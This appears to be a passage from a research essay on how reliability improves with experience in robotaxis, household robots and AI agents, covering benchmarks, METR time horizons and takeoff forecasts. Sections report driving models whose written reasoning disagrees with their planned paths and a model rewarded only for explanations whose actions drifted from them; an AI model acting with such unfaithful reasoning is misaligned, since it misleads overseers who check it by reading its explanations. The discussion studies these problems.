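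Waymo's own baseline shows that a general model can get a respectable score with little driving data. Xu and colleagues trained Google's Gemini Flash on the 2,037 training clips, about 11 hours of driving, using none of Waymo's internal data. But a small image network with no language model scored 7.54, slightly higher than the Gemini baseline. Knowledge from the web gave the baseline no visible advantage there.

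The best score among the early entries was 7.99, from a reasoning model called Poutine. By October 2026 the best published score was 8.14, according to Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). They used Alpamayo 1.5, a reasoning model that Nvidia had trained on another type of car with different cameras. They left the model unchanged, converted its inputs and outputs by fixed rules, and trained only a small controller on 120 of Waymo's scenes. *SWIFT* (2026), which came out a month later, describes a different kind of model that scored 8.01.

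Seo and Joa's result is good evidence that driving skill can carry over to a new vehicle. It is weaker evidence that the skill can carry over to new kinds of situations, since Nvidia's driving data very likely include construction zones, cyclists and debris too.

### What an average score can hide

Because the minimum score is 4, a model that scored 9 in four scenes out of five and turned the wrong way in the fifth would still average 8. The margins are also generous. At 25 miles per hour or more, a car can end up 7.2 metres further forward than the rated path after five seconds and still receive full marks, even though that distance could be enough to make it hit a pedestrian instead of stopping in front of them.

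Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, looked for dangers that the scores could miss. In 151 of Waymo's scenes, they checked whether each model's path added any threat that the recorded driver's path did not have. Their own version of Poutine added at least one in 65% of scenes, and RAP, which doesn't use a language model, did so in 51%. Among the highest-scoring tenth of paths, 40% still added a threat.

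These figures are not crash rates, because reviewers had to count any plausible future danger and many of the threats concerned driving quality. Poutine's paths added a collision threat in 17% of scenes and RAP's in 9%. The top tenth contains only about 15 scenes, so the 40% figure represents about six of them.

The pattern of failures is more worrying, because Poutine and RAP have very different designs but tend to fail in the same scenes. Of the scenes in which at least one of the models added a threat, both did in 73%. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, the overlap would be about 40%. Averaging over many scenes can make these systematic failures look like occasional bad luck.

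### Does the reasoning help?

Nvidia's first model in the series, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), learned from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. Nvidia also prepared 700,000 clips with written explanations linking what the driver could see to what the driver did. It then trained two versions of a small model on these clips, one to predict only the path and the other to write an explanation first. Reasoning reduced the path error by about 5% on ordinary scenes and about 12% on hard ones, as expected from Olson's argument.

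The results in simulation are less certain. Across 75 difficult scenes, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene. The average distance between events that were the car's fault hardly changed. The other road users only replayed their recorded movements.

Motional, another robotaxi company, built the nuReasoning dataset with researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles. Kannan (2026) reports in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that the company selected the dataset's 20,000 clips from 10,000 hours of human driving. The clips come with notes on where things are, why the driver's decision made sense and what could have gone wrong with other choices. They make up about 1% of the original driving, so they are not especially rare either.

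Huang and colleagues trained nuVLA on these clips with and without the notes. Its planning score, out of 100, was 8 points higher with all three kinds of note. nuVLA did not write out any reasoning during testing, so the notes seem to have taught it what to pay attention to. A version that wrote out its reasoning before choosing a path scored slightly lower and took more than eight times as long.

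*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested models on KITScenes LongTail, a new collection of unusual scenes, without training them on it first. On a scale from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert, two standard driving models scored 3.3 and 3.5, while Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, which write out their reasoning, scored 4.7 and 5.1. But when the researchers hid the written reasoning from the part of each Alpamayo model that plans the path, the scores went up very slightly.

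| Comparison | Where reasoning is removed | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, path error on hard scenes | Training and driving | 0.99 m | 0.87 m |
| nuVLA, planning score | Training | 65.0 | 73.1 |
| nuVLA trained on decision notes, planning score | Driving | 70.9 | 70.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, KITScenes score | Driving | 4.81 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 2, KITScenes score | Driving | 5.10 | 5.06 |
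| Alpamayo 1.5, simulated scenes passed | Driving | 243 of 300 | 252 of 300 |

Reasoning gives clear gains when it is part of the training. When researchers remove it only while the car drives, performance changes slightly, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The last row comes from Seo and Joa, who ran each scene once, so a gap of nine scenes could easily be chance. The advantage of the Alpamayo models in KITScenes must therefore come mostly from something other than the words they write while driving, perhaps their training or the amount of driving data used.

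Wagner and colleagues compared the steering and speed changes that each model described with those in its planned path. Depending on the model, the two disagreed on steering, speed or both in 50% to 97% of scenes. Such mismatches are a problem for anyone who hopes to check a car by reading its explanations. For most models the written plan was better than the path, but for the Alpamayo models the path was usually better.

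The written reasoning does matter in some scenes. In one example from Seo and Joa, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it should change lanes where no lane change was possible, and its path then followed the mistake. They raised the number of simulated scenes passed from 252 to 262 by adjusting how strongly the reasoning affected each step of the plan. Reasoning may help in some scenes and do harm in others, which would leave the average almost unchanged.

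Nvidia's training experiments also show that a model's explanations can improve without its driving improving. When Nvidia rewarded a model only for good explanations, the grade for its reasoning rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but its paths matched its explanations less often and became slightly less accurate. Adding a reward for consistency fixed both problems. A well-reasoned explanation is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that the car will do the right thing.

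### Familiar kinds and missing kinds

The nuReasoning results provide some evidence that collecting examples still helps. Alpamayo 1.5, which had not trained on the dataset, scored 50 on the test. Two older models that had trained on it scored 56 and 58, even though they lack language reasoning. Part of the gap may come from different cameras, and half of the scoring formula rewards driving like Motional's recorded drivers. Still, the gap suggests that broad training and an ability to reason don't yet make up for a lack of closely matching examples.

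In another experiment, Huang and colleagues limited work zones to a fifth of the training clips, and the planning score fell from 73 to 68. The smaller number of clips may explain some of this fall. Still, work zones vary a lot, and nuVLA seems to have gained from training on many of them even though it already had the general concept.

None of these tests measures q, because none of them removes a kind of situation from the training data and then tests the model on it. Engineers could do this by deleting every driving clip that shows an animal, training the model, and then testing it on scenes with horses, cows and deer. They would leave animals in the web pretraining data, since the test is whether the model can use that knowledge when driving. Comparing the model with a second one trained with the animal clips would show how much the missing experience mattered.

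Makers can only delete the kinds of situation they have thought of, though. A harder test would have outsiders invent new situations after the maker has frozen the model, and stage them on a track or in closed-loop simulation. They would need to count each kind of situation separately, because how a model handles 1,000 versions of the same flooded street is little evidence of how it would handle a loose horse.

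How many kinds they need depends on the safety target. Suppose the invented fleet, which meets 5 new kinds per million miles, is allowed one serious failure from this cause per 100 million miles, a distance in which it meets about 500 new kinds. If every failure is serious, q must be below 1 in 500, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 new kinds without a failure. If only one failure in ten is serious, q can be as high as 1 in 50, and about 150 new kinds without a failure are enough.

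Waymo's hidden test contains 1,505 scenes, about the right number, but they fall into the same 11 categories as the training clips. The hypothetical fleet would have to drive another 525 million miles to encounter 1,500 more new kinds of scene.

A large fleet could nevertheless produce the most convincing evidence that general knowledge can do what Olson says. Its cars would have to keep encountering new kinds of situations at the expected rate, while failures the first time they encountered each kind became very rare. To see this, the company would have to record the first encounters that went well, because a log of only crashes and poor driving makes every new situation look like one the car couldn't handle.

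## Household robots: variety of places against hours of practice

A robot that handles objects usually starts by learning from demonstrations, in which a person performs a task while sensors record the movements. Ten hours of demonstrations can come from one kitchen or from ten. Researchers can vary the number of places and the number of hours separately to find out which stops helping first, which is much harder to do with a fleet of robotaxis.

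Lin and colleagues (2024) did this with two simple chores in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. In one, a robot arm picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and puts it on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad. People recorded the demonstrations with hand-held grippers, so they could work in many places without bringing a robot.

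The researchers recorded about 120 demonstrations of each chore in each of 32 places, with different objects in every place. They then trained 21 networks per chore on different subsets, ranging from one place to all 32. Each network made 40 attempts in eight new places with new objects, and a tester gave up to three points for each step of the chore.

| Training data | Demonstrations, about | Points missed, pouring | Points missed, mouse |
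|---|---|---|---|
| 16 places, half the demonstrations | 900 | 22.8% | 15.8% |
| 16 places, all the demonstrations | 1,800 | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| 32 places, half the demonstrations | 1,800 | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| 32 places, all the demonstrations | 3,600 | 12.5% | 7.9% |

Doubling the demonstrations in the same 16 places didn't help. Spreading 1,800 demonstrations over 32 places instead of 16 cut the missed points by two thirds. Some of that is luck, since with only 40 attempts per network the scores vary by several points. Across all the numbers of places, the share of missed points fell roughly as a power of the number of places m:

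missed points ≈ c · m^(−a)

where a is 0.58 for pouring and 0.68 for the mouse, and c is a constant for each chore. On this smoother curve, doubling the number of places removes 33% of the missed points for pouring and 38% for the mouse.

The researchers found no such law for the number of demonstrations. In a separate test with 16 places and four sets of objects in each, scores stopped rising at about 800 demonstrations, and eight times as many brought no further gain. For chores of this difficulty, the researchers recommend collecting about 50 demonstrations in each place before moving to another.

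With that recipe, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for two more chores, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Success rates in new places were between 85% and 92.5% for the four chores. The pouring robot succeeded 85% of the time overall, but in only two of five attempts in one of the eight places.

### Doubling the hours or the homes

Suppose a household robot has trained in 32 homes, with at least 50 demonstrations in each, and fails at a chore 20% of the time in new homes. If failures fall at the same rate as missed points, doubling the number of homes lowers the failure rate to about 13%. Doubling the hours in the same 32 homes leaves it at about 20%.

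A robot that spends another hour in the same kitchen mostly sees the same drawer handles, worktops and lighting. In the discovery model, experience n is therefore better counted in homes than in hours, at least for difficulties that differ from one home to the next.

Counted in homes, the returns diminish fairly slowly. A tenfold cut in failures would take 29 to 53 times as many homes, whereas a power law with β = 2 would take 100 times as much experience. The measured exponents correspond to a β between about 2.4 and 3.2. They also exceed 0.5, which Mobileye's noisy learner could not do with any tail, so noise from familiar scenes doesn't seem to have limited these networks much.

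That is encouraging, but each curve was fitted to six data points, between one and 32 places. Lin and colleagues had too few data points to estimate a floor, the share of failures that no number of places would remove. For example, a gripper that can't hold a very flat mouse will keep failing however many homes supply the data. The researchers calculate that reaching 99% of the maximum score on the mouse chore would take 1,191 places, but they did not test this. At 50 demonstrations per place, that would be about 60,000 demonstrations for one simple chore.

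### A robot in a stranger's kitchen

Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds general models for robots, tested longer chores in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025). It had two-armed robots on wheels put dishes in a sink, pack things into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed. The company trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version saw the same number of distinct examples, so only the variety of places changed.

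The average score generally rose with the number of training locations. The researchers also trained a control version on data from the test homes. The 104-location version did about as well without having seen those homes, which suggests that unfamiliar surroundings no longer lowered its performance much.

The robot still hadn't mastered the chores. The score is the share of steps completed, and the control version also left some steps undone. If a robot fails about as often in a home it knows as in one it doesn't, most of its remaining failures have a cause other than unfamiliarity with the home, and adding more homes to its training is probably a poor way to remove them.

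Data from the 104 locations was also not enough by itself. Versions trained only on the wheeled robots' data did much worse, including one trained in the test homes. Those robots supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of the full model's training. The rest included data from robot arms fixed in place in many other homes, data from laboratory robots, and images and text from the web.

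Removing the data from the fixed arms or from the laboratory robots made the model significantly worse at the chores, and removing both made it worse still. Removing the web data made no significant difference to the chores, but it made the robot worse at picking out kinds of objects missing from its robot data. The figure of 104 therefore understates the variety behind the result, because the fixed arms had worked in a wider range of homes.

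### Practice on its own mistakes

Physical Intelligence next let robots practise. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) start with a model that has learned a task from demonstrations and have it attempt the task hundreds of times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.

A separate network then learns to predict, from what the robot's cameras see, how much longer the task will take, with failure counting as a very long time. The difference between its predictions before and after an action shows whether the action helped:

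advantage = expected time left before − time taken − expected time left after

Suppose the network predicts 60 seconds remaining when the robot reaches for a sleeve. If it predicts 50 seconds remaining five seconds later, the robot is 5 seconds ahead of the first prediction, so the advantage is 5 seconds. If the sleeve slips and the new prediction is 70 seconds, the advantage is −15 seconds. The researchers label actions with a high enough advantage "positive" and the others "negative", and they treat all human corrections as positive. They train the model on all the data, including the failed attempts, and then run it with the label set to "positive".

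The tests covered laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes. Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for double espressos and for button-up shirts, one of the hardest laundry items. Success rates ended above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

With T-shirts and shorts, a first round of 300 attempts raised the success rate above 90%, and a second round mainly made the robot faster. Successes per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. Box assembly needed more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones in each round. Its successes per hour fell after the first round but were double the starting rate after the second.

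In another experiment, the researchers laid out one orange T-shirt in a way that often made the robot misfold it. They counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centered and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

This result is compatible with Lin's finding that repetition soon adds little, because that finding concerns human demonstrations rather than a robot's own attempts. A person demonstrating how to fold a shirt rarely leaves the collar face down, so the thousandth demonstration contains little more about that mistake than the fiftieth, while the robot's own attempts contain many of its mistakes.

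Practice has diminishing returns too, since robots, like cars, have fewer failures to learn from as they improve. At a 20% failure rate, 300 attempts contain about 60 failures, but at 1% only about three. Each round also takes staff time to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

The experiments don't measure whether practice in one home reduces failures in another. The researchers ran the robot for more than two hours in a new home, where it folded items it had not seen before, but they give no success rate for that session.

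### The latest figures from 2026

MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that a later Physical Intelligence model, π0.7, folded clothes with two industrial arms. It had learned folding only on much smaller, hobby-grade arms, though it had used the industrial ones for other tasks. This suggests that experience can carry over between robots as well as between homes. In October, the company opened its latest models to outside developers, who can train them further on their own data and use them on their own robots (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

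Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published the clearest recent numbers for unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials in 30 homes it had never entered, compared with 9% for a version without pretraining on the company's recordings of human behavior. The Chinese technology site ifanr (2026) gives Helix 2.5's count as 237 successes in 420 trials.

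According to a Chinese report by Tencent Technology, a robot tidying a living room had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. The robots had not seen the homes or objects before, but they had trained on all three chores (tidying, folding towels and making beds) in other places.

The comparison with 9% is also limited because the weaker version started from random settings, with no pretraining. It shows that pretraining helps a great deal, but not that recordings of people are better for this than the web images and text used to pretrain many other robot models. Some of Figure's peers deny that the model generalizes at all, according to the Chinese outlet GeekPark (2026).

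Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed data from the site where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate in homes where nobody had collected any data, and it used half as much task data. Varied data from other places had made up for the lack of data from those homes.

Recordings of people are a cheap way to get that variety. Figure says it gains about 35 minutes of them every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. Physical Intelligence found that its models became able to use such recordings only as their robot data grew larger and more diverse, so the recordings may not fully replace robots working in many settings.

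Reported success rates are far higher in factories. At a conference in July 2026, Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot put the rate at 99.99% on an electronics production line, according to Dong Jing of the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. Yao also estimated that robots would need around 100 million hours of data to do common tasks out of the box with a basic success rate of 70% to 80%. At its present rate of collection, Figure would need about five and a half years to gather that much, if recordings of people count toward the total.

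Some of the fastest recent progress may have depended little on robot experience of any kind. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks of robot control. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November. General language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots, but most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

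### A thousand robots in one warehouse

Suppose one home in 50 has push-to-open drawers with no handles. A thousand robots in a warehouse without such drawers will never encounter one, however long they work. If a company puts a hundred robots in a hundred randomly chosen homes, there is an 87% chance that at least one of those homes has them.

In Lin's experiments, a network trained to pour in one place scored only 5% of the possible points in new places. In another set of tests, training in one place gave a score of 14% with one set of objects and 36% with four. With 16 places, the score was about 74% whether training used one set of objects or four. The fitted curve gives about 93% for 100 places, though that is an extrapolation from 32.

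A warehouse owner may still be right to prefer the thousand robots. When Lin and colleagues trained with 32 sets of objects in one place and tested with new objects in that same place, the networks missed only 6% to 7% of the points. The thousand robots would also encounter the warehouse's own rare problems, such as a torn box jammed under a shelf, ten times as often as a hundred robots there. But their hours would be poor evidence about homes, just as Waymo's street miles were poor evidence about freeways.

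### What a 99% success rate leaves out

A household robot that succeeds 99% of the time and does 20 chores a day fails about once every five days. Most of those failures might be harmless, such as a towel left half folded. If one failure in a thousand is dangerous, for example a cloth left on a hot stove, then a dangerous failure happens once in 100,000 chores.

As with Waymo's session in the car park, a short test would almost certainly miss this kind of accident. One robot would have to do about 300,000 chores, which would take 41 years, for testers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Ten thousand robots in customers' homes would do 200,000 chores a day and cause about two such accidents daily.

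Amin and colleagues had their robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours, long enough for 234 double espressos at the test limit of 200 seconds each. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 drinks would have about a 2% chance of appearing in 234 drinks.

A success rate also combines failures that differ greatly in importance. In the box-assembly tests, most failures occurred because the robot ran out of time. A robot like that could go from 90% to 99% just by working faster, without making any fewer dangerous mistakes. As with Waymo's fleet, outsiders would need counts of each kind of failure and of how often people had to step in, but robot companies have mostly published single success rates.

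## AI agents: Karpathy's forecast and the speed of AI progress

A household robot that goes from a 90% success rate to 99% fails a tenth as often. Engineers call each tenfold reduction in failures another nine. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who had led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, used nines to explain why AI agents would take longer than many people in the industry expected. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

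A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only one nine of reliability. Karpathy guessed that Tesla had added two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, an agent that starts at 90% would need about seven to ten years to add four more nines and reach 99.999%.

That agrees with Karpathy's forecast of a decade, but he didn't calculate it this way. He called it an intuition from some 15 years in the field. His main reasons were that agents lacked abilities such as remembering what someone had told them and operating a computer well. He also set a high standard, an agent that a company would use in place of an employee or an intern.

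Nines of reliability matter most where failures do the most harm. Karpathy thought casual programming could often do without them, but that a mistake in commercial software can be as bad as a car crash, for instance if it exposes the personal data of millions of people.

Patel objected that self-driving engineers had spent much of their time teaching cars to see and giving them some common sense, which language models now provide from the start. He suggested that putting an agent into a new job might be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy replied that the models still had many gaps and that he did not expect them to generalize perfectly without further work. Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical.

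The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted at the time that such obstacles could slow progress, and he mostly did not dispute the argument about nines. But he disputed how reassuring it should be, replying that ten years is still very little time and that a gradual transition ends in the same place as a sudden one. He also rejected Karpathy's view that economies would keep growing at about 2% a year even with AI as capable as people.

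### Agents a year later

The most detailed record since then is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

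OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. This could distort the trend in either direction, because people learn which tasks agents do well but also give them harder tasks as the agents improve.

None of these success rates has reached 90%, the first nine. Success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled, but the failure rate fell by only 30%, from 77% to 54%. Each further nine requires cutting the failure rate by 90%.

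Researchers nevertheless find the agents very useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at list prices.

An agent with a low success rate can still be worth using if its failures are easy to catch and do little harm. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. At a 46% success rate, the researcher saves about 53 minutes per task on average, and would break even at 17%. This calculation no longer holds if nobody notices the failures, or if one of them can destroy a month's work.

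So agents became useful to at least one demanding group of users within about a year, without the nines of reliability. They have done less well against Karpathy's own standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. OpenAI's researchers also criticized their agents' research judgment.

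OpenAI's trend is a poor guide to when the later nines will arrive, because two rules that fit the March and October figures exactly give very different dates. If the failure rate keeps shrinking by 30% every seven months, agents will reach 99% success on two-to-four-hour tasks in about six and a half years. If the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) instead keep nearly tripling every seven months, agents will get there in about two years and eight months.

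### How long a task can be at 99%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. The 50% time horizon is the length, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it gets this number. Skilled people do each task so that METR knows how long it takes, agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of success against length:

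p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two numbers give a k of about 0.81. The first column of times below extends the curve with that k to higher success rates. The second assumes GPT-5 had the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work.

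| Success rate demanded | Task length on METR's type of curve | Task length with a constant chance of failure per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 min |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds | 12 seconds |

All the rows below the 80% row are extrapolated. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. One of its evaluations involves about 1,000 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent and all succeeded, they would only show, with 95% confidence, that the agent's success rate is at least 99.7%.

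The choice of curve already affects the 80% horizon. In March, METR (2026) found that for recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The two columns differ by a factor of about four at 99% and seven at 99.9%.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have risen together. If METR is right and the shape of the curve stays the same, Karpathy's rule follows. On either curve, going from 99% to 99.9% reliability at a fixed task length takes three or four doublings of the horizon, and each later nine takes about the same number. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. At that pace, a nine takes 13 to 16 months. At the slower average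 for 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, a nine takes about two years, much as it did at Tesla.

Progress in early 2026 was faster than that average. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January forecast that the best 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after its predecessor's release. The margin of error was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

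METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's results with data from inside two AI companies. The extrapolation gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

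OpenAI's published rates support the low figure. In October, success fell from 46% to 35% as the typical task doubled in length. A METR-style curve through those two points reaches 80% success at about 16 minutes and 99% at about eight seconds. Nobody would delegate a research task that short, so length is probably not the main reason these agents fail.

Some of the tasks may be impossible or badly described. If one in ten is, no agent can exceed 90%. The 26.7 hours is also estimated from a general index of AI capability rather than measured directly, so part of Naam's gap may come from the conversion. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is unlikely to disappear entirely.

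An agent can also be highly reliable on some kinds of work even when its average success rate is much lower. GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that were about as long as its 50% horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks belong to the first group can rely on the agent much more than "50%" suggests. Trying again won't help with the tasks it always fails, which are like edge cases that a fleet has encountered but not learned to handle.

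Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful. Karpathy's missing nines of reliability may therefore be easier to add in coding, where training can reward correct answers automatically, than in choosing what to work on.

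### From doublings to years

For machines that learn from deployment, the time needed to add a nine of reliability depends on how fast their experience grows. If the residual failure rate falls in proportion to n^(−s), where n is the amount of experience, cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/s) times as much experience, or about 3.3/s doublings. In the discovery model, s is 1 when rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, 0.5 for a power law with β = 2, and 0.2 for one with β = 1.25.

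Waymo's total mileage rose from 127 million to 271 million in nine months, a doubling about every eight months. If the fleet instead drove a constant 50 million miles a quarter, the next doubling would take about 16 months and the one after that about 33.

| s | Doublings for a tenfold cut in failures | Years if the fleet stays at 50 million miles a quarter | Years if total miles keep doubling every 8 months |
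|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 12 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 134 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 16.6 | 136,000 | 11 |

The last column assumes that growth can continue, which is plausible for the first two rows. With s = 0.5, the fleet would end up driving about 27 billion miles a year, or 1% of what Americans drive now. With s = 0.2, it would have to drive about nine times as much as all Americans do now. Growth would stop long before that, and progress would then be far slower than the table shows.

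Whether Karpathy's rule holds therefore depends on whether work is measured in years or in driving. While experience doubles at a steady pace, each nine takes as many years as the one before, whatever the value of s. But it takes 10^(1/s) times as much driving, or 100 times as much when s = 0.5. A company with a growing fleet may not notice the effect of this increase on its schedule until the growth slows.

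AI agents can gain experience much faster than cars because a company can run another copy on computers it already has. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI now run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, an elevenfold increase. An elevenfold rise in total experience would be about 3.5 doublings, enough for one nine with s = 1 but only half a nine with s = 0.5.

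However, agents don't automatically learn from every task. OpenAI's success rates rose partly because it trained new models with better methods, so we can't work out s for deployment experience from those rates.

### Two views of takeoff

Karpathy expects the physical world and everything around a product to keep slowing progress. His example is self-driving, which he considers far from finished more than a decade after he took a flawless demonstration ride in a Waymo. He told Patel that robotaxis were still few and expensive, and that remote staff had taken over part of the driver's job. Laws, insurance and public hostility also take time to deal with. People have stopped Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and Karpathy expects agents to meet similar resistance.

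Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the office data and adds that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a takeoff may be close, since a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI by itself, less than a year away. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of this. By Mowshowitz's account, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

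Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

METR's finding is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz infers from this that the full case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubled rate of improvement on well-defined tasks is compatible with Naam's 12 minutes because the two numbers measure different things. AI can speed up research a great deal while people still divide up the work and check it.

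Faster AI research doesn't by itself put more machines into streets and homes, but Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that the number of machines could also grow quickly. They estimate that once AI can do all the mental work, robots and the factories that build them could double in number about once a year using existing physical technology, and that later doublings would be faster.

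If experience also doubled once a year, a nine would take 3.3 years with s = 1, 6.6 with s = 0.5 and 16.6 with s = 0.2. Steady yearly doubling is slower than Waymo's recent pace, so a heavy tail would still cause long delays. But if each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, the same nines would take 2.6, 3.9 and 4.9 years, and the heaviest tail would take only about a year longer than the middle case.

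The disagreement about physical takeoff is therefore largely about whether growth keeps speeding up. It would have to speed up while the machines are still unreliable. A robot that often fails is hard to sell and may lose its permission to operate, as Waymo's cars did on California's freeways. Either problem would slow the growth that was supposed to make the robots better.

Factories are the easiest place for such growth to start, because their owners can keep conditions nearly constant. AgiBot already reports 99.99% success on one production line. But a million robots building other robots would learn little about kitchens, just as a thousand robots in one warehouse never learn about unusual drawers, because they don't encounter them. The number of robots could therefore grow very fast while their reliability in homes and on streets improved much more slowly.

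### Which delays AI can shorten

After the first known school-bus failure, Waymo took eight weeks to correct the software in every affected car. AI agents could shorten most of that work. They can search the logs for similar cases, look for the cause, write the correction and test it in a simulator. They can also do this for hundreds of problems at once.

AI agents can't make a rare event happen sooner on a real road. Suppose a tenfold cut in failures takes 12 months of engineering and 12 months of waiting for rare events. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the total falls from 24 months to 13.2, and even instant engineering would leave the 12 months of waiting.

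AI can also shorten the wait for rare events by finding overlooked cases in old recordings or simulating events before they occur. More robots would also encounter rare events sooner. The remaining delay would come mostly from events that nobody has thought of and from changes in how people behave once the machines are common. A system that handles unfamiliar situations correctly the first time avoids much of this delay, but its maker would still need a long record on real roads to prove that it can.

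Much of the work on software and on AI itself does not require waiting for rare events to occur in deployment. A program's faults are already in its code, and AI systems have found some that decades of use never exposed. Research on new models does have to wait for experiments to run, but a company can shorten that wait by using more computers or choosing better experiments. This is a good reason to expect AI research to speed up before robotaxis or household robots do.

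The need to check agents' work can still slow their progress. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a company needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. Thousands of agents can do that many in a day, and the test takes little human time if a program can mark the answers. If a person has to spend 20 minutes on each answer, the marking takes 1,000 hours.

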